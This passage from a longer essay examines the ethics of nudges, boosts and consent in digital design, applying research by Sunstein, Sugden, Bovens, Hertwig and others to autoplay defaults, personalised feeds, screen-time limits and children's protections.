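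Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". By this standard, a default that helps someone go to bed at the time she planned serves her goal, even though she never agreed to the default.

The economist Robert Sugden objects that planners can't observe this judgement and have to guess it. They usually try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, perfect reasoning and complete self-control. In a 2016 paper with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued that this question may have no answer. A diner might take cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. She may feel more like eating whatever she sees first. She has made no mistake in reasoning, so perfect reasoning would not tell her which feeling to trust.

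The same could be true of a viewer who watches one episode with autoplay off and two with it on, and is content the next morning either way. Models in which a reflective self judges an impulsive one don't fit her well, because she has no settled plan for the evening.

Sunstein replied in 2018 by distinguishing three groups of people. The first know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it. The second have a self-control problem that they recognise. The third would be happy with the result of either of two opposite nudges, or would come to prefer whichever they received. He accepts that a planner cannot use the third group's own judgement to decide what to do.

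The Netflix trial probably included all three. The people who planned to turn autoplay back on seem to have known what they wanted. Others had struggled to stop. Some who planned to keep it off may have come to prefer this only because the trial had made them try it. If so, a planner could not have discovered their preference by asking them beforehand.

Planners do have some evidence to guess from, such as the time limits that people kept without being paid to in the trial by Allcott and his co-authors. This shows that some viewers want help, but it doesn't identify them. In *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective*, Grüne-Yanoff reasonably concludes that those who propose a nudge must show that it will serve the people it affects, because it works whether or not those people understand or approve of it.

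Sugden would rather give people opportunities than steer them towards what a planner thinks they want. For autoplay, that suggests an easy off switch. Such a switch does little for people who never look for it, which is also its weakness in the Digital Fairness Act.

### Telling people about the nudge

*Misconceptions about nudges* (Sunstein, 2018) argues that nudges are generally transparent and always respect people's agency. A government can also make a nudge more transparent by explaining it. A video app might display the message "Autoplay is off because many people watch for longer than they intend to. You can turn it on here." This would answer the objection that the influence is hidden, unless the nudge worked only on people who hadn't noticed it.

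Several experiments have tested whether telling people about a default weakens its effect. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about medical care at the end of life. Some forms came with treatment to prolong life already selected, and others with comfort. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards, then let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced choices in both cases.

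Hendrik Bruns and colleagues reported similar results in 2018 from a laboratory experiment with real contributions to reducing carbon emissions. A suggested amount led people to give more. Some participants learned that the suggestion might influence them, some learned its purpose and some learned both, but none of these messages significantly changed its effect. In 2019, Yavor Paunov and colleagues found that explaining how a default works could make people more likely to accept it.

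So defaults do not seem to depend on secrecy, which helps anyone who wants to use them openly. But the same results cast doubt on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's claim that once people know about an influence, it becomes one more reason they can weigh, and the decision is their own again. If people could weigh the default and set it aside, we would expect telling them about it to make more difference. They may have agreed with the default, or not cared much. They may also have known about its influence without being able to correct for it.

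Research by Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar in 2016 suggests that the last explanation is at least partly right. Disclosing a default did little to weaken its effect, but asking people to spell out their preferences for both options did weaken it. Telling viewers about autoplay may therefore satisfy a duty of honesty without giving them much more control, while asking what they want from the evening might give them more.

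None of these experiments concerned screen time, and most measured a single decision. A viewer, by contrast, sees the effect of an autoplay default several times a night and has many chances to change it. Disclosure might also provoke people who dislike the source, as the government's savings plan provoked some of Arad and Rubinstein's students.

### Giving others permission to nudge

People can also agree to a nudge without choosing its details. Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, points out that someone who wants to eat better can rearrange her own kitchen, but she can also ask her husband to plan healthier meals or choose an employer with a good canteen. In the last two cases, she gives someone else permission to nudge her. Bovens extends this to politics, arguing that citizens who elect a government that adopts nudges are using their own weaknesses for a shared purpose, as a person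 does with a self-nudge.

Consent within a marriage is very different from consent by an electorate. The woman can tell her husband to stop, but a voter on the losing side never gave permission. Bovens would protect such people by requiring nudges to be transparent and easy to resist. Turning autoplay off by default meets both conditions if the notice is clear and the switch is easy to reach, but an unannounced ranking change meets neither.

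A related worry is that nudging gives governments power that citizens cannot control. In *Power to nudge*, the political philosopher Andreas Schmidt calls such power "alien control" and argues that nudges are compatible with freedom if they are transparent and under democratic control. He adds that companies already nudge people without outside control, so public nudges that limit this private power can leave people freer.

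Schmidt's argument applies well to attention-capturing design, because users cannot vote out TikTok's ranking team the way voters can remove a government. They can leave the app, but many are worse off if they leave and their friends stay. The argument assumes that the public rule limits the company's power. A government that could secretly tell a platform what to promote would instead add its own uncontrolled power to the company's.

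### Steering that changes for each person

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for a nudge that uses data to adapt to each person and keeps adjusting as they respond. An ordinary canteen nudge puts fruit in the same place for everyone, whereas a hypernudge would move the bowl for each customer, using data showing that one takes fruit only when she is alone and another only after a bad night's sleep. Personalised ranking already works like this, usually to hold people's attention.

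Feeds that constantly adjust to each user are the hardest case for defenders of nudging because the safeguards they mainly rely on fail. A notice can explain a fixed default in one sentence, but nobody can usefully explain thousands of small adjustments that keep changing. People can't compare notes with friends, who see something else, and they can't easily resist a change that looks like an ordinary feed. Yeung argued that privacy notices and a consent button do not solve the problem.

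Yet targeting is also what would make some protective measures worth having. Take the pause from the earlier example, which gains 1 for a user with present bias and costs 0.5 for a user without it. Suppose that 30% of users have present bias. A pause for everyone would do slightly more harm than good:

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 per user

Now suppose the service can predict who has present bias and shows the pause to 80% of those users and, by mistake, to 20% of the others:

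0.3 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.17 per user

The targeted pause does more good than harm, but the service has to identify people's weaknesses without asking them. It could use the same predictions to find people who will keep watching if the next video is good enough. A regulator who required the pause would have to trust the company not to use them this way, or inspect its systems.

Consent to a system's purpose may be a workable substitute for consent to each adjustment it makes. A driver doesn't approve every turn her navigation system suggests, but she chose the destination, can see whether she is getting there and can switch the system off. A video app could ask a user what time she wants to stop and adapt its pauses to help her do so. An ordinary feed also adapts to her throughout the evening, but without asking her to choose the purpose.

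### Whether boosts are different

Defenders of boosts, including Hertwig and colleagues, say boosts avoid these problems because they need a person's cooperation. The learner decides whether to use the skill and can use it for a purpose her teacher didn't intend.

Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge versus Boost*, deny that this gives boosts as a class a moral advantage over nudges. They argue that any distinction between the two that shows one to be permissible and the other suspect already assumes that conclusion. They consider distinctions based on typical examples and on how each kind of policy causes its effects.

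Self-nudging, such as hiding an app icon in a folder, counts as a boost, although it works on the user much as a default does. If a technique's mechanism determines whether it is objectionable, this boost is as suspect as a nudge. A defender could say it counts as a boost because it respects the user's autonomy, but that would make "boosts respect autonomy" true by definition. The claim then couldn't help anyone decide whether a particular policy respects autonomy.

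Bovens reaches a similar conclusion and says that labels such as "nudge" and "boost" served academic marketing more than moral analysis. In *A reply to Luc Bovens*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) accept that labels can oversimplify, but argue that policymakers can learn from these labels which values and which view of human ability a measure is based on.

Sims and Müller are right that calling something a boost does not make it permissible. But cooperation can still matter morally when it is real. A woman who hides the icon has decided to do so and knows why it is hidden. If a company hides it for her, the effect on her may be the same, but she did not make the decision. The difference depends on who chose the measure and whether they can undo it, and a policymaker can check both without settling whether to call it a nudge or a boost.

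One measure can be a boost for one person and a nudge for another. Bovens discusses advice to parents to make family meals longer so that children eat more fruit and vegetables. The parents learn a skill, but the children just have their meals arranged to change what they eat. Similarly, a course that teaches parents to set up their teenagers' phones is a boost for the parents and a nudge for the teenagers.

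### Lessons that steer

The cooperation argument is harder to defend for school lessons, because pupils have to attend and someone else decides what they learn. Compulsory attendance is a weak objection by itself, since schools also make pupils learn fractions, and nobody can force a pupil to use a skill at home. The content of the lessons is a more serious issue.

Anyone who designs a lesson on spending less time on a phone assumes that less is better. A pupil who uses social media to keep in touch with cousins abroad might learn more from a lesson on finding the cousins' messages without getting lost in the feed. The choice of skills can also suggest to pupils who is responsible for overuse. If they learn only self-control, they may conclude that overuse is their own failing. A lesson on how companies test autoplay would show them that the design also plays a part.

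One way to tell a boost from disguised steering is to ask what would count as failure. Suppose pupils compare the time they spend on each app with the time they would like to spend, learn how to change their habits, and half of them decide to change nothing. If the school considers this a good result, it has left the goal to the pupils. If it revises the lesson until average app use falls, it is pursuing its own goal and using the skill as a means.

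Boosts can also exploit framing, the effect of presenting the same facts in different ways. Two hours a day on a phone is an eighth of a sixteen-hour waking day. It also adds up to just over thirty 24-hour days a year. Both figures are correct, but a teacher who wants to alarm the class will choose the second.

Presenting medical risks as counts, as Hertwig recommends, still leaves this choice. Bovens describes a diagram about breast cancer screening for 200 women. Four of them die of the disease without screening and three die with it, but screening also leads three others to have treatment they did not need. A campaign could truthfully say that screening cuts deaths from the disease by a quarter, or that it saves one woman in 200. The National Health Service declined to publish the diagram, and Bovens wonders whether it feared that women would stay away from screening. He thinks health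 officials may sometimes "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

Hertwig and colleagues reply that the diagram was incomplete because it left out false alarms, and that people need all the facts to make such a decision. They do not trust institutions with interests of their own to make the trade-off for patients. But their reply also shows how much depends on which facts a diagram includes. This one was meant to inform, yet a patient could not have known from looking at it that something important was missing.

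### Designs that ask first

Some measures seek people's agreement instead of arguing that they don't need it. They differ mainly in when they ask.

| Design | How the person agrees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-nudge | By making the change herself | It reaches only people who act |
| User-chosen limit | By setting it in advance | She may object when it takes effect |
| Required choice | By answering before she can continue | A hurried answer may mean little |
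| Nudge plus | By thinking about a nudge and accepting it | The prompt to think may push her too |

Consent is clearest for self-nudges. Someone who installs one sec, whose pause reduced app openings in data from its users, knows what it will do and can delete it. But people who would welcome such a pause get no help if they have never heard of the app.

A self-chosen limit raises the question of which decision to respect. At noon the woman agrees to a limit of one hour, and at midnight she wants to remove it. People can normally withdraw consent whenever they like, but if changes take effect only the next day, as in the limits trial, she has to wait. That seems acceptable, because she accepted the rule knowing what it was for and the wait is short. A year-long lock would be harder to defend, because during that year she might change her mind for good reasons and not just because it was late.

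Requiring users to choose comes closest to removing the steering. The app asks "Should the next video start by itself?" and gives two equal buttons. Hausman and Welch's objection is weak here because nobody has chosen the answer for the user. The order and wording of the buttons can still influence people, as they do in consent notices, so a regulator would have to specify both. Sunstein has also argued that forcing people to choose can be paternalistic when they would rather not. Answering one question about autoplay takes little effort, but answering a separate question for every feature in every app would be burdensome.

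Peter John and Sanchayan Banerjee proposed "nudge plus", which combines a nudge with a prompt to reflect on it. Autoplay might be off when the woman installs the app, and after a week the app could ask how her evenings had gone and whether she wanted to keep the setting. She would then be judging a setting she had tried, which would help because some people discover a preference only by living with a default.

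The evidence for nudge plus comes from research on other topics. In an online experiment on food choices that Banerjee, John and colleagues published in 2023, reflecting before a nudge led people to choose more sustainable meals. This is encouraging for designers who fear that reflection will undo a nudge, but it doesn't show that people consented in any deeper sense, because the prompt to reflect can also steer them. "Did you sleep well this week?" and "Did you miss your favourite shows?" would both make the woman reflect, but would probably lead her to different answers.

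### Children

Adults can object more forcefully than children that a nudge treats them like children, because parents and schools already decide many things for children without their agreement, such as when they go to bed. The objection from consent is therefore weaker against defaults that protect children, but stronger against features that hold their attention, because a nine-year-old can't meaningfully agree to a streak and her parents may not know it exists.

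Someone still has to consent on the child's behalf, usually a parent. But a parent's consent can mean as little as a click on a cookie banner if the settings are hard to understand. Some parents have no time to learn the settings, and a child's protection should not depend on whether they do. Protective defaults that a parent can change depend less on the parent's attention than controls that the parent has to switch on.

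Children's own views should count for more as they grow up. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child refers to their "evolving capacities", but European data protection law sets a fixed age. When a service relies on consent to use personal data, children can give it themselves from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 if their country has lowered the limit. A 14-year-old who understands how autoplay works may therefore be able to consent in one country but need a parent's consent in another.

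A rule could follow her development more closely. A service might keep autoplay off for a ten-year-old unless a parent turned it on, let a fourteen-year-old choose with a parent, and ask a seventeen-year-old directly. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults should protect children's ability to make their own choices later. That right supports limiting features that interfere with a child's sleep and schooling. It also supports teaching her to set her own limits and giving her some practice, since she will receive the adult version of the app at 18.

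Hidden steering is hard to justify even for children. A parent who secretly had an app show duller videos at bedtime might get a quieter evening, but the child would learn nothing from it and might trust the parent less if she found out. Young children would not understand a notice about how videos are ranked, so the app's maker could explain the change to parents and give the child a simpler signal, such as a picture of a moon when the app switches to its night setting. A teenager can read the explanation herself and will probably have an opinion about it.
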